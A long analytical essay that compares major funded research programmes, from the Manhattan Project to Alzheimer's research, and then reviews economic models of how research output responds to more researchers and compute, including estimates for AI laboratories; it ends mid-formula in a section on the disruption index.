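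Physicists knew the principle of the atomic bomb before the US Army spent anything on building one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within months several groups found that each split releases neutrons that can split further atoms. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235. The true amount was far higher, but their calculation helped convince the British government that a bomb was practical.

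Nobody knew how to produce enough material for a bomb, so the Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once. It enriched uranium by three processes in Tennessee and made plutonium in Washington State. The designers at Los Alamos planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would fizzle. A small group had been studying implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The laboratory reorganized around this method in August 1944 and tested it eleven months later. Money and talent clearly sped up the solution, but somebody had already proposed implosion, and everyone knew exactly what it had to do.

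German physicists also knew the principle behind the atomic bomb, but their government spent roughly a thousandth as much as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists, so money doesn't explain the whole difference.

Apollo was meant to land Americans on the moon and bring them back. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, and the first landing came in July 1969. The Congressional Research Service puts the full cost up to 1973 at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* gives a much higher figure, about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing, probably because it counts more supporting projects and uses a different price index.

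The engineers could calculate much of what they needed in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the rocket equation, in which a rocket's mass at launch divided by its mass after burning its fuel equals e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. A single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second must weigh about 20 times as much full as empty to gain 9 kilometres a second. In 1962 NASA used calculations like this to compare three ways of reaching the moon, so it didn't have to build all three. It chose to send down a small lander while the main ship stayed in orbit.

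### Cancer research after 1971

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some of its supporters hoped for victory over cancer by 1976. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the 1980s, wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that everyone knew this was too optimistic. According to The Cancer Letter's *An opportunity for Trump* (2025), the institute's share of the federal health research budget rose from 16% to 25% in five years. Spending on the cancer programme grew about tenfold in twenty years, or threefold after inflation. Thurman's *Curing cancer or curbing immigration* (2025) puts total spending since 1971 at about $322 billion in today's money, roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

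Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the late 1970s, often had to explain why curing cancer was taking longer than building the atomic bomb or landing on the moon. His answer in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991) was that those were engineering projects, with the science advanced enough for people to plan and schedule the work in detail, whereas nobody could predict what further research cancer would require. Upton had an interest in excusing slow progress, but others had raised the same objection at the start. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who compared the effort to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity."

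The programme's leaders largely agreed with the critics about the science. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the panel behind the law, recalled in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* that they needed basic research before they could hope for cures. Much of the money went to basic research. DeVita wrote that in the 1980s the institute received about a quarter of the federal health research budget but supported half of the country's research in molecular biology.

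One of the programme's largest early efforts was a search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but research on tumour viruses led to a more important discovery. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and colleagues showed that a virus that causes tumours in chickens had picked up its cancer gene from normal chicken cells. Healthy cells therefore carry genes that can cause cancer when altered. Nobody had planned this discovery, but the programme made it more likely by funding a lot of basic biology.

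Patients benefited later. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) gives a five-year survival rate of 70%, up from about half in the mid-1970s. Survival rates can rise just because doctors find tumours earlier. Someone who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a survivor if the diagnosis came at 62, but not if it came at 67. Death rates, which don't have this problem, fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, so laboratory research accounts for only part of it.

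### Fusion and the money that never came

Researchers on controlled fusion want to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Physicists already knew the nuclear reactions by the 1950s, when they worked out the main ways of confining the fuel. But magnetic fusion needs fuel at more than 100 million degrees, and the hot gas, called plasma, lost heat much faster than simple theories predicted. Physicists therefore understood the reactions without understanding how the plasma behaved. In 1982 a German team found by accident that plasma can switch into a state in which it holds heat about twice as long, which no theory had predicted.

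The US energy research agency, ERDA, estimated in its *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars and could start running between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding. In a 1980 law, Congress made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national goal and declared that a lack of funds, rather than technical barriers, was limiting progress (U.S. Code, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering*). Then oil became cheap again. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the government never carried out the law's provisions and cut fusion budgets heavily in the 1980s and 1990s.

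Nuclear News (2002) reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100-million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics, a 1995 review panel thought a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was reasonable if the funding was provided. That target was about 30 years away, compared with 22 years for the reference date in the 1976 plan.

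Supporters of funding can fairly say that fusion never got the money the 1976 estimate called for. But that estimate came from the agency that would have spent the money, and a fusion project that did get its money also ran late. The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers and cost about $3.5 billion to build, was supposed by 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. It first succeeded in December 2022, though the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel gave back. According to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), it was still the only machine to have succeeded as of August 2026.

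Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company for which Shankland writes, hopes to be next with a machine called SPARC. Its chief executive said that SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The machine depends on unusually strong magnets. If a reactor's size, shape and ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stay the same, fusion power rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. The magnets use a type of superconductor that physicists discovered in 1986, and manufacturers needed many more years to produce it in quantity. No fusion budget could have bought these magnets in 1980, though money might have paid for a much larger reactor with weaker ones.

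Private investors have since begun funding fusion. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) gives a six-year total of $14.24 billion, nearly a third of it from the latest year. The investors are funding dozens of companies with different designs, which would have been hard to justify in a single government plan.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

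In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build computers that reason. The project used logic programming, in which people write rules and the computer answers questions by proving statements from those rules. One rule might be that X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. The planners wanted special machines that would carry out many proof steps at once, reaching between 100 million and a billion steps a second. A typical workstation managed about 100,000.

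*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the Japanese project at ¥54 billion, about $417 million, and the number of young engineers at around 100. The project built working parallel machines and new programming languages, but ordinary processors improved so fast that companies had little reason to buy special ones. According to a New York Times report of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and the government was offering the software to anyone who wanted it. The newspaper thought that Japan's willingness to persist, normally a strength, had become a liability.

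*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) objects that the project's aim was basic research for the international community, never commercial success. *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) also credits the project with spreading knowledge, but doubts that it is a model for others. By the standard of basic research, the larger disappointment is that AI advanced through neural networks rather than the logic programming the project had chosen. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper on backpropagation four years into the project, and LeCun's group trained its digit reader on a single workstation three years after that. Logic programming had looked like a sensible choice in 1982. The United States spent about $1 billion on a rival programme that didn't achieve machine intelligence either.

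The project also had a clear numerical target, logical steps per second, so engineers could measure their progress. But a computer doesn't learn anything its programmers left out of the rules just by proving statements faster.

### Alzheimer's disease and quantum gravity

Alzheimer's researchers had a promising hypothesis but no quick way to test it. Patients' brains contain plaques made of the protein fragment beta-amyloid. In 1991 geneticists found that some families with early Alzheimer's carry mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from. The next year John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that a build-up of amyloid sets off the rest of the disease. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues later estimated that companies spent $42.5 billion on clinical trials and related development between 1995 and 2021, much of it on drugs against amyloid. In 2012 the US government set a goal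 of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025, and it raised its research spending to more than $3 billion a year.

Most of the Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid failed. Lecanemab, which won full American approval in 2023, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial with about 1,800 patients. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which some doctors think is too small for patients to notice. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that researchers with other theories had struggled for decades to get grants and publish their work. Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis point to the genetic evidence and argue that doctors gave the drugs too late, since amyloid starts to build up many years before symptoms appear.

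A field can stay with a wrong hypothesis for a long time even if everyone in it is reasonable. Suppose researchers are 80% sure of a hypothesis, and that 70% of the drugs based on it will fail for other reasons even if it is right, while all of them will fail if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower their confidence only to 74%, and it takes four failures to bring it just below 50%. If each trial takes five years and companies run them one after another, four failures take 20 years. Four experiments that take two weeks each would take about two months. A rich funder could also run the four drug trials at once and have all the results after five years.

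Quantum gravity is the search for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It has no central budget, and its main cost is theorists' salaries. Physicists have worked on it since the 1930s, and many of the best have spent their careers on it since the mid-1980s, but no experiment has confirmed a theory. The effects they most want to see should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. A ring with the same magnets would have to be roughly 2,500 light-years around to reach those energies.

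Without experiments, theorists judge ideas by their consistency and by what other theorists find promising. Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that supporters of string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, held so many university posts that rival theories could hardly develop. String theorists reply that people were drawn to the theory by its results, such as a 1996 calculation of the entropy of certain black holes. Both may be right, and hiring more theorists would not settle the question. Money might help more if spent on laboratory experiments, such as one proposed in 2017 to test whether gravity can link the quantum states of two tiny objects.

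### What separates the cases

| Programme | Principle known at the start | Early measure of progress | Several approaches funded | One hypothesis dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Compared on paper | No |
| Cancer | No | For some treatments | Yes | No |
| Fusion | Partly | Yes | Yes, unequally | In part |
| Fifth Generation | No | Yes, but a poor one | Few | Yes |
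| Alzheimer's | No | No | Few for a long time | Yes |
| Quantum gravity | No | No | Yes, unequally | In part |

Of the seven cases, only the two quick successes had a known principle to work from. Knowing how something should work also makes the other conditions easier to meet, because people can tell what to measure and which alternatives to fund. Seven cases are too few to work out how much each of the four overlapping conditions contributes.

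Total spending is a poor guide to which programmes succeeded. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American research on energy technology, which cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008. Energy research cost more than Apollo but achieved much less. The Service notes that energy researchers had to pursue several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that their inventions had to sell. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, and hardly cared about the price. Energy research also received much less funding at its peak, about 0.1% of GDP compared with 0.4% for each of the other two.

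Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a similar test in *Nature* in 2008 (introduced in Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). They argued that a technology can solve a problem when it embodies the main link between cause and effect, people can agree on whether it works, and research improves a technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three conditions, but methods for teaching children to read do not. These rules identify problems on which research is likely to deliver what its funders want. They don't imply that research without an existing core is a waste, and the cancer programme is a good example of such research being worthwhile.

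The atomic bomb and the moon landing show that money can greatly shorten the time from a known principle to a working machine, so they are weaker evidence about fundamental advances than their fame suggests. The discovery of cancer genes is better evidence that money can bring new concepts sooner, but its funders were looking for something else and could not have predicted when it would come.

### Two halves of the mRNA story

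Both sides of the argument cite the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as evidence. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gets cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961, and in 1990 a team showed that mice injected with mRNA for a new protein make that protein. But injected mRNA breaks down quickly and can cause inflammation. Katalin Karikó, who worked on these problems at the University of Pennsylvania, failed to win grants and was demoted in 1995. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed that slightly altering mRNA's building blocks largely prevents the inflammation. Vaccine makers also needed fatty particles to carry the mRNA and a way to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. Other researchers had developed the particles over decades,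 and the method for holding the protein in shape came from work on an earlier coronavirus.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first mRNA vaccine against it that December. The fastest previous development of a new vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had cost roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020. It backed six vaccines built on three technologies and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Both mRNA vaccines succeeded, but the one from Sanofi and GSK fell far behind after a problem with the dose.

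The conditions fit this second half very well, because the principle was known and so many people were catching the virus that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced clear results within months. But all six vaccines relied on the same assumption, that the spike was the right target, which happened to be correct.

The decades of mRNA research before the pandemic are harder to classify. Hussain Lalani and colleagues, writing in *The BMJ* in 2023, counted $337 million of American public spending on the relevant research between 1985 and 2019, compared with about $31.6 billion during the pandemic, most of it to buy doses. The 44 years between the discovery of mRNA and the fix for inflammation are some evidence that big ideas can't be hurried. But the experiments behind that fix were not expensive, and reviewers had turned down the person who wanted to do them. A few million dollars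 in the 1990s might have saved several years if someone had been willing to fund an unpopular project, though reviewers also turned down many projects that would have led nowhere.

Spending on HIV vaccines has achieved far less than spending on COVID-19 vaccines, because researchers lacked a basic principle to build on. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Funders have spent several hundred million dollars a year on the search for more than two decades, and researchers have tried several technologies, including mRNA, but there is still no vaccine. People often recover from COVID-19 with some immunity, which showed that the body can learn to defeat that virus. Hardly anyone clears HIV without treatment, and it mutates so fast that researchers still don't know how to produce lasting protection.

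### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked and the Fifth Generation project because it failed publicly. Many ordinary programmes met some of their goals a few years late, but people rarely write books about them. For a fair test, historians would have to list every programme that announced a goal and a date, without looking at the results, and have judges rate what was known at the time.

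The ratings in the table are affected by hindsight. Knowing that the bomb worked makes it easy to say that its principle was known beforehand. In 1939, Niels Bohr thought that separating enough uranium-235 would require turning a whole country into a factory. A known principle does not guarantee success either. Soviet engineers understood rockets as well as anyone, but their moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. They had started late, spent less than the Americans, and divided their effort among rival design bureaus.

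Another reason heavy funding and slow progress often go together is that governments spend the most on important problems that nobody has managed to solve cheaply. The pattern therefore doesn't show that funding slows progress. Cancer research may have been slow because cancer is a hard problem, and it might have been much slower without the money. DeVita believed that without the funding the country would have lost decades in getting new treatments to patients. He had run the programme, so he was not a neutral witness, but nothing in the record refutes his view.

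Comparing similar efforts is more informative than studying single cases, because it holds some differences roughly constant. The American and German bomb projects suggest that money mattered a great deal once the principle was known, while the COVID-19 and HIV vaccine efforts suggest that it mattered less when an essential part was missing. Statistical studies of grants can compare many more cases, but the sums are usually much smaller.

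### AI research against these conditions

AI companies know how to improve their present models by adding compute, better text and more training on problems with checkable answers, and they can predict part of the effect. This work resembles the Apollo programme. But nobody has a comparable method for producing the abilities that Sutskever and others think are missing, such as learning as reliably as people do from a few examples. The human brain proves that such learning is possible, but physicists also knew from the sun that fusion was possible without knowing how to keep a plasma hot in a laboratory.

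Progress is much easier to measure in AI than in any of the slow fields. A new architecture can show an advantage within days, while an Alzheimer's drug needs years, so researchers should discover wrong assumptions sooner. The risk in AI is closer to that of the Fifth Generation project, whose engineers could improve a measured result without getting nearer to their goal. Researchers may learn little from benchmarks of present abilities about an ability that nobody yet knows how to test.

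Most of the money in AI supports large transformers, though many companies and universities work in the field and some start-ups pursue unusual designs. The leading companies run separate, competing projects, but they may all be overlooking the same problem. The Manhattan Project paid for methods that, if they failed, would fail for different reasons. Five companies that all train transformers provide much less protection against failure if the transformer itself is the obstacle.

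AI researchers have also settled on a dominant hypothesis, but with better evidence than Alzheimer's researchers had. Amyloid drugs kept failing, whereas larger and better-trained language models have kept improving and can now prove famous theorems. It is reasonable to put most of the money into an approach that works, but as long as it works, few people have a reason to look for alternatives.

The AI industry is investing more than any of these programmes did. Its $1 trillion of investment this year equals about 3% of American GDP, while spending on the bomb and the moon landing each peaked at 0.4%. But the AI spending is spread over several countries, and much of it pays for answering customers' questions. The funding depends on those customers and on investors. Funding for the bomb, Apollo and energy research rose and fell quickly, and fusion research lost its funding when oil prices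 dropped, long before the physicists had finished.

An AI company can hedge against its main approach failing more cheaply than the Manhattan Project did, because a backup approach needs no separate factories. Researchers working on a different architecture can usually use the same chips, provided the architecture suits that hardware. Los Alamos could change course in 1944 because a few people had already spent a year on implosion while most of their colleagues worked on the gun.

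## How research output responds to more people, money and computing power

The bomb, cancer and fusion programmes differed too much to show how much a field gains from ten times as many researchers. Economists estimate this with a research production function, a formula that relates the rate of new results to the number of researchers, their equipment and existing knowledge. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and forecasters have adapted it to AI.

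### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S the number of researchers. The formula is

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ / A^β

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of the additional work repeats what others are doing. In Price's orchard, going from 1,000 people to 2,000 raised the number of apples picked by 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. When it is above zero, the same number of researchers achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises, perhaps because each new method has to beat a better existing one, or because newcomers have more to learn.

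Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and a technology is improving by 10% a year. With ten times as many researchers, the rate rises to about 32% at first, because 10^0.5 is about 3.16. But the larger field also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After ten years the technology improves by 7.6% a year, compared with 5% if the field had stayed the same size, so the boost has shrunk from a factor of 3.2 to 1.5.

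The boost fades because the larger field is further ahead. That field doubles the technology in 3.2 years instead of ten, and it reaches any other fixed level in about a third of the time, whatever the value of β. For someone waiting for a particular level of performance, duplicated work therefore limits the benefit of a larger staff, but the increasing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't reduce that benefit further.

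As ideas get harder to find, the yearly percentage gain from a constant number of researchers gradually falls towards zero. The field has to keep growing to hold the gain steady. When it does, the technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, a ratio called the return to research.

Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model had no such decline, so a constant number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a constant rate, and doubling their number would double that rate. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the Roots of Progress website, recounts Jones's objection. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987, but economic growth did not speed up nearly as much.

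### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for the same pattern in individual technologies. They divided each technology's rate of progress by the "effective" number of researchers, which is total research spending divided by the average income of men with a university degree. This measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to lower-paid researchers.

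Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found that by 2014 a doubling took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. With a narrower definition of relevant research, the factor is 8. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

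For medicine they measured progress in years of life saved, and research effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials.

| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in progress per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Cancer, counting papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, counting trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
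| Heart disease, counting papers | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, counting trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

Machine learning shows a similar pattern. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which compared the number of people publishing on computer vision with progress on 56 performance measures. The number of authors had grown about tenfold, but progress was no faster. The same held for language processing. This is weaker evidence than the chip data because many such measures have a ceiling, so a program that already labels 95% of photographs correctly has little room to improve.

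Progress can continue even as ideas get harder to find. Research effort on chips doubled roughly every ten years and chip density every two, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. *Draft for comment* makes a similar argument, and a later post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, adds that people also get better at finding ideas. Bloom and colleagues suggest that output per researcher fell so steeply in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so fast. A field that spends heavily and succeeds will use up its easy ideas early, so falling output per researcher doesn't mean the money was wasted.

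### The trouble with counting ideas

The 18-fold figure depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the result reverses if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, so by that measure researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive. Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues switched to fixed amounts for medicine by counting years of life.

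Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could together turn the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed into a fall. Leaving out research on other products reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of the remaining semiconductor research concerned other uses, such as solar cells, the rise would be 4-fold. If the best people left for software, so that the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas, there would be no rise. If old companies also became half as good at using ideas, the number needed would have halved. They present this as an exercise, and think it very unlikely that the number stayed constant.

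Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and questioned whether the effective number of people working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

Their reply is persuasive about percentage growth, which is also how AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, but it doesn't settle whether ideas in the ordinary sense have become rarer.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but grow less for a given number of patents. Patents are a rough measure of new ideas, since a company can split one invention across several patents.

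### When the money goes into pay

A research budget can double without doubling the number of researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that when the government spends more on research, much of the money raises the wages of people who would have done research anyway, because most research spending goes to salaries and the supply of scientists responds only slowly to pay. Using American survey data, he found large effects on pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

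Suppose a funder doubles its budget and researchers' pay rises by 30%. The funder can then employ 54% more people instead of 100% more, and with a λ of 0.5, output rises by only 24%. If there is nobody else to hire, output doesn't rise at all.

Other employers also have to pay more. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of electrical engineers, whose higher wages raise costs for computer manufacturers that get no government money. Similarly, an AI company that outbids its rivals for experienced researchers speeds up its own work, but the field gains only if those researchers become more productive in their new jobs. Over a decade, high pay can draw more students into the field, so the effect on wages should be strongest when budgets rise quickly.

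Bloom and colleagues estimated the amount of research by dividing spending by the income of graduates in general. If researchers' pay rises faster than that of other graduates, this method counts part of the increase as additional research.

A sudden expansion may also lead to more duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues note that λ could be lower when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and that economists have not agreed on its value. This matters for the leading AI laboratories, whose staff has grown by a factor of two to three each year.

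### Compute as a second input

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a formula for AI has to include experiment compute. The simplest way to combine it with labour is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research effort = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

where K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is between 0 and 1. Doubling both doubles research effort. Doubling only one raises it by less, but more of either always helps.

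If a company divides its budget between researchers and compute as well as it can, γ equals the share it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that split held for research as a whole, doubling the staff would raise research effort by 26% and doubling the compute would raise it by 59%. But a company that can't find enough good people at the going wage spends less on them than it would like, so their share of its budget understates what another researcher would add.

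At the other extreme, researchers and compute cannot replace each other at all. If every researcher needs one cluster of chips and there are 100 clusters, the 101st researcher adds nothing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. The table shows how research effort changes when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

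| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 0 (no replacement) | No change | No change |

With a σ of 0.5, research effort can never exceed twice its original level, however many people join. Small differences in σ have little effect when a laboratory adds 20% to its staff, but they largely determine the result of a forecast in which research labour grows a hundredfold.

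The same limit applies to better equipment. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another, some done by people and some by machines. If machines account for 40% of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.4%. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and each additional improvement helps less.

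### Two answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

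On this basis Whitfill and Wu put σ at 2.58, which would mean that additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing better experiments. But experiments may have to grow along with the models, since a test on a network the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about a method meant for a model thousands of times larger. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies did not shift their spending towards researchers. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

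The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only about a tenth of research and development compute. That suggests a very different ratio, though the two sources may define training differently. A constant error would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, especially the lower one, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

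The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, close to Cobb-Douglas, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. Companies may have bought more compute mainly because larger models worked better, in which case their purchases would have risen somewhat even at constant prices.

How well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments may matter more than either number. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. Small tests understated the transformer's advantage but did show one, so a shortage of large experiments would not have stopped its inventors. Such a shortage could stop researchers from discovering an idea that shows no advantage below a certain size.

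Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question to future research. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

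### When researchers and compute grow together

Whether one input can substitute for the other matters less as long as companies increase both, as they have so far. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI laboratories' research inputs have roughly tripled every year, while the compute needed for a given result has fallen to a third each year. These estimates imply that each doubling of research inputs has come with about one doubling of efficiency, a return of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

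These figures are uncertain because published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for everything developers do to improve a model. With inputs tripling each year, the return would be between 0.4 and 2.1. If the gain depends on model scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the apparent return to research comes from larger training runs.

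With a return of 1, progress in methods would eventually slow in proportion to any slowdown in the growth of research inputs. If those inputs grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, efficiency would eventually grow by 50% a year too. If spending stayed high but stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### Large ideas in an average

These formulas, like the compute-equivalent gain, do not distinguish a fundamental advance from many small improvements. Efficiency triples whether researchers make twenty refinements that each raise it by 5.6% or find one new architecture that triples it.

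This can mislead a forecaster even if the formula fits past data perfectly. Suppose that half of a field's progress, on a log scale, comes from refinements and half from large ideas, which arrive every ten years on average. If the field then hires ten times as many researchers, suppose refinements arrive 3.2 times as fast but large ideas arrive no sooner. The overall rate of progress still roughly doubles, so a forecaster who sees only the total might expect the next large idea in five years instead of ten. The opposite error is possible if newcomers are better at finding large ideas than at refining old ones.

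A fundamental advance can also make ideas easier to find again. The transformer gave researchers a new design to refine, much as the transistor did for engineers who had been working with vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues asked whether such new technologies make up for the decline in progress per researcher within each old one. They measured progress across the whole American economy using total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while progress per researcher had fallen 41-fold, so new technologies had not made up for the decline.

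Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. It fell slightly in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, and it was lower in Italy in 2019 than in 1970. Their objection weakens the evidence that new technologies fail to make up for the decline, but it doesn't show that these technologies do make up for it. The question is even more open for AI, because only one new architecture has replaced its predecessor in language modelling since researchers began keeping the relevant data. An estimate of β from the years since 2017 mostly reflects how quickly refinements of the transformer get harder to find, and it could be far off once a new architecture replaces it.

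## How team size, crowded fields and grants affect new directions

A research production function can estimate how much faster a field improves when it gets more people, but not whether any of them started something new. Some sociologists of science look for new directions by studying how later authors cite a paper. Economists have compared scientists who did similar work under different conditions, which gives better evidence about what funders can change.

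### Scoring a paper by what later authors cite

Most of the citation studies use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed for patents in 2017. It assumes that when a paper breaks with the past, later authors cite it and stop citing the older work it drew on. When a paper refines something, later authors usually cite the older work as well. To compute the index, researchers take all later papers that cite the new paper or anything in its reference list. F is the number that cite only the new paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The formula is

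disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

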